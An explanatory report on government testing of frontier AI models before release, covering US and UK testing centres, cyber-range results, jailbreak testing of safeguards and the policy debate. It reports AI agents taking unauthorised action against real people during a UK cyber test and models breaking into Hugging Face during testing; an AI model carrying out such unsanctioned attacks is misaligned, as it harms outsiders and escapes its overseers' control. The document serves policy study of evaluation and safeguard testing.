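# Government testing of powerful AI models before release: who wants it, how it would work and who would do it

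## What testing before release means, and how it became a security question

Government testing before release means that a public body examines a new AI model for dangerous abilities before its developer offers it to customers. In the United States the work has fallen mainly to a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards for industry. The centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both rely on agreements with developers. No federal law requires an American company to hand over an unreleased model, and through 2026 security officials, legislators and the companies argued over whether one should.

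### Frontier models and the several meanings of "release"

The debate is about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so nobody can identify its dangers from a product description. The most capable models also change over time, so a rule about them needs a measure of which models qualify. In 2023, US President Joe Biden used the computing power that goes into training a model, which a company can estimate before the model exists. Donald Trump's measure, in 2026, is how well the model performs at cyber operations, which requires testing to determine.

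*Deployment* means putting a model to use. It usually happens in stages, so more than one date can count as the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, says an early version became available to staff on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that selected partner organisations would also have access, for defensive cybersecurity only. The general public was never given Mythos Preview but did get Fable 5, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes as a version with the same underlying capabilities and more guardrails.

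The six weeks of staff use were *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model in its own work before or without any release. This stage has its own risks, because a model that works on a company's systems can damage them. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, which it had not done for any earlier model.

A *pre-deployment evaluation* is a test for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards that takes place before people outside the developer can use the model. The name is a little misleading, since the developer's own staff may already have worked with the model for weeks. A capability test measures what the model can do at its most dangerous, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is for a user to reach those capabilities despite the refusals, filters and monitoring that the developer has added. A model can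 do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### Access, testing and the power to stop

People who call for "government testing" may mean any of three things. The first is access, which means that officials can use the model, perhaps only to protect their own networks. The second is testing itself, in which officials measure what the model can do. This takes specialist staff, computing time and an idea of which results would be alarming. The third is the legal power to stop a release, which a government can hold without ever having tested anything. A rule that uses this power in advance is a *release gate*. It may require only that a review be finished before the model is released, which imposes a waiting period on the developer, or it may require the model to pass the review, which is close to requiring a licence.

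Existing arrangements combine these elements in different ways. NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for publishing the results or cover every frontier company. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers access and classified benchmarking in separate clauses and provides that neither authorises a compulsory licence.

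On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed that order, his Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls, the rules that govern sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night that the company had concluded it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

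The US government had already helped to test Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of requests. Officials acted after learning of some way around the safeguards. Anthropic says the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It also says other companies' models could do the same work without a bypass. This is only Anthropic's account, and the letter to the company gave no details of the concern. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

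No published standard connected the testing to the stop, so outsiders could only guess at the motive. Trump had already told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the same administration, told his followers he could not tell whether the June directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or just extreme hawkishness about national security. Others thought the company had brought the directive on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. "Eventually a government takes you at your word," the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote in a post that Kahn quotes.

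Anthropic protested against the directive, but said in the same statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". After the controls were lifted, it promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they could look for weaknesses.

### Why the same model worries and attracts security officials

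Security officials care about these models because the same skill can help both defenders and attackers, most clearly in software. Large programs contain flaws that their makers do not know about, called zero-day vulnerabilities, and an intruder who finds one first can use it before a fix exists. A model that is good at finding these flaws can help the company that maintains the program to fix them, or help a criminal or a foreign intelligence service to break in.

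Defenders need more time than attackers, however. A defender has to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else, and get it installed on every machine that runs the program, including those at hospitals and small banks with hardly any technical staff. An attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Defenders therefore gain a lot from having a new model some weeks before everyone else, and much of the American policy on early access is meant to provide this head start more than to reach a verdict on the model. Trump's White House names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with AI-enabled defence.

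Governments have long experience with goods that have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service compares frontier models under the 2026 order to the sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states to control such goods. The models raise a similar concern but are harder to control. Officials can decide who may buy a laser, one shipment at a time, while a popular AI model reaches hundreds of millions of people at once. If its developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, nobody can take them back.

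Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are the other long-standing concern. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) describes the danger as a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, make, acquire or use such weapons. Testers call the difference a model makes to such a person *uplift*. Here too the knowledge has good uses, and Biden told officials studying the threat to consider how AI could help counter it. A head start is less useful in this field, though, because a hospital cannot install a patch against a new pathogen. If a test shows serious uplift, the useful response is to strengthen the model's safeguards or withhold it.

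The dangers listed in Biden's order also included models escaping human control or oversight through deception. Trump's order sets its threshold by cyber capability alone. The Congressional Research Service sees this change as part of a continuing shift in federal attention from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattack. Anyone who proposes a government test has to decide which of these dangers it should cover.

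### From the 2023 order to the 2026 elections

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its main demand on developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Companies that were building very large models, or showed an intent to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how those weights were protected, and how the model performed in *red-team* tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report whatever they had found on a handful of dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and the possibility that a model might copy itself.

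The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The Commerce Department could replace these initial thresholds. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

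The order required developers to report the results of their own tests to the government. It did not give officials access to the models or a say over their release. It was still the closest the United States had come to compulsory oversight of frontier models. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

The voluntary agreements remained in place after the change of president. By the spring of 2026 CAISI had carried out dozens of evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Techzine's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI allow the government to test AI models*. But the administration generally argued that regulation would slow American companies in a race with China, and it faced little pressure to go further.

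The pressure to test models before release came from Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would not make the model, its most capable, generally available, largely because it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers with no human guidance. Instead Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations use the model to look for flaws in their own products. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported the company's warning that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it on their own defences.

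Nobody had made Anthropic do this. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic says the decision did not stem even from its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous models. This was uncomfortable for officials because a private company had judged its product too risky to sell and had chosen who would get it first, and no federal testing rule would have stopped it if it had judged otherwise.

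Soon afterwards, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI test their unreleased models. Some officials talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve medicines before sale, but Tech Policy Press found that the order being drafted expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign the order on Thursday 21 May. According to Lawfare, it cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way by plane.

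Accounts of why Trump postponed the order vary. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the text, did not want to endanger the country's lead over China, and feared the order "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026). Some anonymous sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that several chief executives could not attend. Fortune (2026) attributed the delay to lobbying by technology billionaires. The lobbying and Trump's objection are compatible, and the later text supports them better than it supports the scheduling explanation. The revised order, which Trump signed on 2 June, kept the ban on licensing but cut the government review period, during which a company might have to wait, from 90 days to 30. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive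 Order*, read the cut as a response to worries in the White House and in industry that the order could lead to regulation.

The export-control episode followed within days of the signing, and over the summer AI models, some still being tested, carried out cyberattacks that nobody had authorised. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on internal and external auditing. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An AP-NORC poll that month found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

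In the midterm elections of 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. From January 2027 the party can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and bring bills to a vote. But it can't legislate on its own, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Trump remains hostile to anything that might slow the industry. Some Republicans have backed restraints, and two are among the sponsors of recent AI safety proposals in the House. As of 4 December, however, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it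 into a final law.

There are four positions on what, if anything, the law should require. Supporters of compulsory government review want the law to make developers submit frontier models for testing and to let officials hold back a model that is too dangerous. Supporters of voluntary government review want officials to test models by agreement, as they do now, while companies keep control of the release date. Others would rely on the companies' own safety commitments and have private auditors check whether the companies keep them. Opponents of any hold on release would let developers release models when they are ready, and would deal with misuse through criminal law and stronger defences, because they expect delay to do the country more harm than good.

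## How a government tests an unreleased model

The four positions differ on who should test a model and who may hold back its release, but the test itself is roughly the same in each. The American and British centres already run such tests by agreement with developers, so their practice is the best guide to what a compulsory test would involve.

### From the access agreement to the retest

A test begins with an access agreement. Under the American centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, evaluators from other agencies may take part and some testing can happen on classified systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026).

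Britain has no major developer of its own, so UK AISI depends on foreign companies and, in practice, on the US government. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review ended. UK AISI said in a letter published that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. By October the institute was testing other recent models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as the AI minister confirmed in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

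Testers usually need more than one version of the model. NIST says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, because refusals hide what a model can do. If a model declines to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. Someone who gets past the refusals, or who steals the model's weights and trains the refusals away, would have access to the model's full ability. Testers therefore measure capability on a version that refuses little or nothing, and safeguards on the version that customers will use.

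Developers often keep training a model during testing, so testers may receive a *checkpoint* (a saved copy from one point in training) that is weaker than the final product. But testing a nearly finished model can come too late for some dangers. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

Nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything, so the testers choose a few threats. A threat such as "help with a cyberattack" is too vague to score, so they break it into tasks that a model either completes or does not, such as finding a flaw in a particular program or stealing a particular password. Officials can steer the choice of threats towards the dangers that worry them most. When the data and testing company Scale AI asked the American centre which area of national security to begin with, the government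 picked chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The tasks also need a safe place to run, particularly in cybersecurity. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. The institute had given them internet access to match what a real attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of each run and a review of how it designs tests. NIST, the NSA and the federal cyber-defence agency CISA have since issued ten voluntary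 practices for such incidents. One of them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, is to confirm that agents are contained before they resume work.

The testers can then begin *elicitation*, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail at a task when given only a bare instruction but succeed with the right tools and more computing time. Testers count that time in *tokens*, the fragments of text or code that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes a set of short cyber tasks on which the institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task, a fairly low limit that lets it compare new models with old ones. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. The institute thinks each of these would take an expert more than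 eight hours. When the institute removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

A fixed budget is therefore better for following a trend, and a generous one for finding out the worst a model could do. The institute acknowledges that its results from capped budgets understate what the models can do.

Before a test score can count as a finding, someone has to decide which scores would be alarming. Under Executive Order 14409, the government keeps its cyber threshold classified, and the Director of the NSA determines whether a model has passed it. Developers also set their own thresholds. OpenAI calls its highest cyber level "Critical", and *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, reported that British test results in December supported the company's view that two of its models had reached it. A threshold usually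 describes a danger in the world, while a test counts completed tasks in an artificial setting. No formula connects the two, so someone has to judge how much the test results show about the danger.

The testers then report to the developer, which decides what to change. Outsiders see only part of this exchange. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their newest models listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none by the American centre. It also reported that the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its own assessments of models in June.

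Testers need to test the version that will be released, because a repair may fail or may cover only the exact problem they described. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of work on its safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But UK AISI could not properly test that version. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He did not claim that the repair had failed, and no published test shows whether it worked.

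### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is a set of questions. DualChem, which Scale AI built with the American centre, has 600 of them on subjects such as molecular design and the synthesis of chemicals. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are realistic, and they are ambiguous because the same process could produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier question sets mostly contained openly harmful requests.

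Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The company also compared the models' ratings of how serious each question's possible misuse was with experts' ratings, and found large differences. Models usually answered even the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they told FedScoop they found no such relationship.

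The accuracy figure measures whether a model can answer correctly and the refusal figure measures how often it declines, but neither shows that a novice could act on the answer. Question sets also become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates from right and wrong answers how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about new models. The harder tasks still do, and recent gains are concentrated in these tasks, which researchers expect to matter most for real risks.

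Testers use a simulated network to find out whether a model can act on what it knows. They build a copy of a company's computer system, place the model inside it or at its edge, and set it a goal such as stealing a protected file. The model must find its own way from machine to machine, and an early mistake can block everything that follows. UK AISI also uses shorter exercises called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a single system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a single skill, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps in the right order.

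Measuring how much a model helps people requires human participants. A controlled uplift trial compares a group that does a task with the model to a group that does it without. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert scores, they also did better than experts who had only the internet.

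The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. This suggests the participants weren't getting the most out of the models, and a more practised user might gain more. The benefit of using a model also varied by task. Scale AI, which published the study, says that participants received a key reference paper for one set of virology questions, which probably left less for a model to add. For safety, the researchers kept the trial on computers and used no biological materials, so it is only weak evidence of whether the novices could have done the work in a laboratory. The study was a research project, not a government review, but an official trial would have the same design and would also take much longer than running 600 questions through a model, because people have to be recruited and given hours to work.

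To test a model's safeguards, testers need the version meant for the public. They try to get help that the model should refuse, and record whether they succeed, how much time and skill it took, and how wide a range of requests their method works on. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak. The result depends on the testers' effort as well as the model. Testers found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours, while Anthropic says thousands of hours of testing found none in Fable 5.

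Safeguards can also fail without a skilled attack. In the biology trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. But a developer may have other protections that a test of refusals does not cover, such as monitoring requests and closing suspicious accounts.

### A 32-step attack and what ten attempts can tell

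One of UK AISI's tests uses The Last Ones, a simulated network belonging to an imaginary company. The model's task is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which requires it to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords and move between machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps in nine groups, and the model is given a standard set of hacking software and a simple program that lets it use the software. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

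AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. Across all ten attempts, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The average is useful because it records partial progress. A model that stops at step 30 is much closer to being dangerous than one that stops at step 3, though neither completes the attack.

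In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the later checkpoint was twice as good as the earlier one, although the results suggest it.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p* and no attempt affects another. The chance of exactly *k* successes in ten attempts is then C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of ten. An exact 95% interval uses this formula to find the values of *p* that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would happen about one time in forty, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

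These intervals overlap a great deal. Overlap alone does not prove that two rates are the same, but a direct comparison also shows no clear difference. If the two checkpoints were equally able and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance would divide the successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The count on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence by itself that the later checkpoint is better. The later checkpoint may well be better, since it also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never did.

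A single completed run is enough to show that the model can carry out the whole attack without human help, at least on this network. An attacker who can keep trying does not need a reliable model. With a true success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would produce at least one success about 83% of the time. That figure overstates a real attacker's chances, because a failed attempt on a real network might alert the defenders, while The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

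Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 31%, by the same formula. This matters when test results decide whether a model can be released, since its developer would like to treat ten failures as proof that it is safe.

By the end of the year, The Last Ones was no longer hard enough. UK AISI spent five months building a tougher network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into the network, although AISI had not planted any route for them to find.

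The models began with no login details and had to recover a stored credential for the administrator of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

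| Model | Simulated network | Completed attempts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
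| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

About a dozen runs are enough here, because chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between always and never. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The figure of just over five hours in some press accounts is for the fastest run.

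The institute calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models might have done better with a larger budget or better tools, so the description is fair in that respect. But a mistake in the network's set-up made the test easier by giving the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

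### What government adds to a developer's own tests

Developers run many of the same kinds of test themselves and know their own models better than any official, but they usually lack secret knowledge of the threats. An intelligence agency may know which step people have failed at when trying to make a weapon, or which weaknesses a foreign state is exploiting. Even if it can't tell a company, it can use that knowledge to design a task or judge an answer. This is the main use of the classified testing in the American agreements. The American centre also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies who regularly comment on its evaluations.

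Such knowledge can also help officials interpret a test's results. Britain's NCSC sees the state of many real company networks. When the Zero Energy results came out, its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, wrote that they did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also wrote that, given the level of security the NCSC usually finds, it was "perhaps likely" that the latest models, working alone, could already break into some British company networks. OpenAI could have measured how often its models succeeded on a simulated network, but it would have known much less about how many real networks are weaker than the simulated one.

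A government can also keep its test questions secret from every developer. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the data that companies use to train models, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests, and the company has withheld DualChem's data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST introduced a programme in July 2026 that grades models on data developers do not have. A developer can also hide questions from its own training teams, but outsiders then have to trust that it did. DualChem still requires some trust, because Scale AI also builds tests for private customers.

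The last advantage is comparison across companies. Developers choose their own tools and token budgets, so readers cannot safely compare scores from different companies' reports. A developer can test a rival's public model, but it will seldom get the rival's unreleased model, let alone a copy without safeguards. A government centre can receive all of them and give each the same test. In July 2026 the British and American centres made such a comparison with released models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with other models on a benchmark in which the model must produce a working attack from a known software flaw, and it gives a 95% interval for each score.

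Governments are also trying to make their testing methods comparable. That month, an international network whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Comparing models also lets officials estimate how long only a few companies will have a dangerous ability. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind the frontier. Haigh concluded from this that open models will probably match the two Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, Help Net Security reported. If he is right, holding back one company's model would give defenders only months to prepare.

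## The case for compulsory government review

Defenders may have only months to prepare for each new level of AI hacking skill, and supporters of compulsory review do not want that time to depend on one company's goodwill. They argue that a dangerous model mostly harms people outside the company that built it, while the company earns money by releasing it. They add that only the government holds certain secrets about the threats, and that a voluntary scheme cannot bind a developer that declines to join. They conclude that the law should make developers submit their most capable models for testing. Many also make the much larger demand that officials be able to stop a release.

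The main advocate of compulsory review in Congress is Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI and is the senior Democrat on the intelligence subcommittee for the NSA and cyber matters. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), issued the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, he welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He granted that Anthropic had behaved well over Mythos Preview, and said that good actors would work with the government quickly but "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm".

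### How well the premises hold up

When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. The developer may lose customers or have to pay damages, but victims cannot recover more than the company owns, and often nobody can prove which model the attacker used.

Government review can be worthwhile for the public even when the developer has no financial reason to wait for it, as some invented figures show. Suppose a month of review would cost a developer $300 million in sales and cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving to the public is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $500 million, so the review is worthwhile even if the lost sales count as a loss to everyone. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any disaster, its own expected saving is $50 million, far less than the sales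 it would lose. The result depends heavily on how much the review reduces the risk. If it cut the chance of disaster by only half a percentage point, the public would save an expected $250 million, and the review would not be worth its cost to anyone.

Congress could also narrow the gap by making developers pay for more of the harm. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. Lawsuits work reasonably well when the damage is moderate and the culprit is known, but they do little about a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth. The premise is therefore most convincing for the largest harms.

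The summer's incidents gave supporters a real example of harm to outsiders. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, and OpenAI did not learn of it for about a week. Ten House members from both parties cited the episode in a September letter as proof that the country cannot rely on developers' "risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. But the break-in happened during a test, so a government review between testing and release would have come too late to prevent it.

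Developers gain from releasing their models, though Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview despite this incentive. Anthropic also provides better evidence that voluntary restraint is not enough. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but the other parts of his plan needed coordination with rivals and governments. If a chief executive who wants to slow down thinks he can't do most of it alone, less cautious companies are unlikely to do it at all. This is a good reason for a rule that binds every developer equally, but it doesn't settle whether the rule should require government testing, since compulsory private audits would also bind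 them all.

Gottheimer uses the secrecy premise to rule out those audits. At a Washington event on 17 November, he said outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reported. He is right that auditors without clearances cannot base a test on an intelligence report. But the government grants clearances to defence contractors' staff and could grant them to auditors, and private security firms learn a lot about attackers' methods by responding to break-ins. The premise also doesn't justify compulsion, because American officials already run classified tests on models that companies hand over voluntarily.

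It is currently hard to find a developer among the largest American companies that refuses government testing, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let the Commerce Department's centre test their models. Supporters of compulsory review can reply that a company can hinder testing without refusing it. It can hand over the model late, supply an early checkpoint, or finish its repairs after the testers have left, as happened when UK AISI could not properly test the launch version of GPT-5.5. A statute can specify what a developer must hand over and when, and set penalties for failing to comply.

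A statute would still not reach every developer. An American law cannot make a Chinese company submit a model before publishing its weights in China. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off government devices, but a criminal could still download the models. Compulsory review would make more difference to open-weight models from American companies. In August the White House told developers that its voluntary testing programme would leave out such models, even though nobody can recall them after release.

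Supporters also argue that a testing law could restrain officials as well as companies. The June export controls showed that the government can already shut down a model without a published standard. In August, a group of senators wrote to the administration that a "rigorous, predictable" process for evaluating frontier models requires a statute (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They wanted companies and their customers to know the rules, and the government to be able to act quickly against genuine risks. Congress could write such a statute and still leave participation voluntary, so the letter supports a law more clearly than it supports compulsion.

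The premises make a good case for compulsory testing of the most dangerous models, but a weaker one for a government veto over their release. A veto is useful only if officials can tell which models are too dangerous to release and use the power only to block those. The June episode gives some reason to doubt that they would limit its use in this way.

### Who wants access and who wants a veto

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in Maryland in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that this could mean using a model through its developer's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it on classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model.

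He also did not ask for a law to compel them. The NSA wants models largely because it wants to use them. Current and former officials told the *New York Times* that the agency was already trying out a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Under a national security directive from June, intelligence and defence agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA can therefore lose out when the government stops a model, as it did when the Commerce Department's export controls temporarily prevented parts of the agency from using Mythos 5.

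Other security officials have asked for time and money. According to CyberScoop, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", and described a balance between moving fast and keeping the technology away from adversaries. Timothy Haugh, a retired general who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, expects AI-assisted attacks to hit sectors with few resources hardest and wants the federal government to intervene. He asked whether the National Cyber Director's office and "what is left at CISA" could produce a plan that Congress would fund, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Both men worry about the danger that supporters of compulsory review describe, but in these remarks neither proposed making a release wait for a government verdict.

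Legislators and campaign groups have made the clearest demands for compulsory review, and they differ over the penalty for failing a test. On 11 May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to pass a government review of their models' cyberattack and weapons capabilities before they could win federal contracts. The American testing centre would develop the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. CNA reported that the rules would cover any company that spends at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earns at least $500 million a year from AI products and services.

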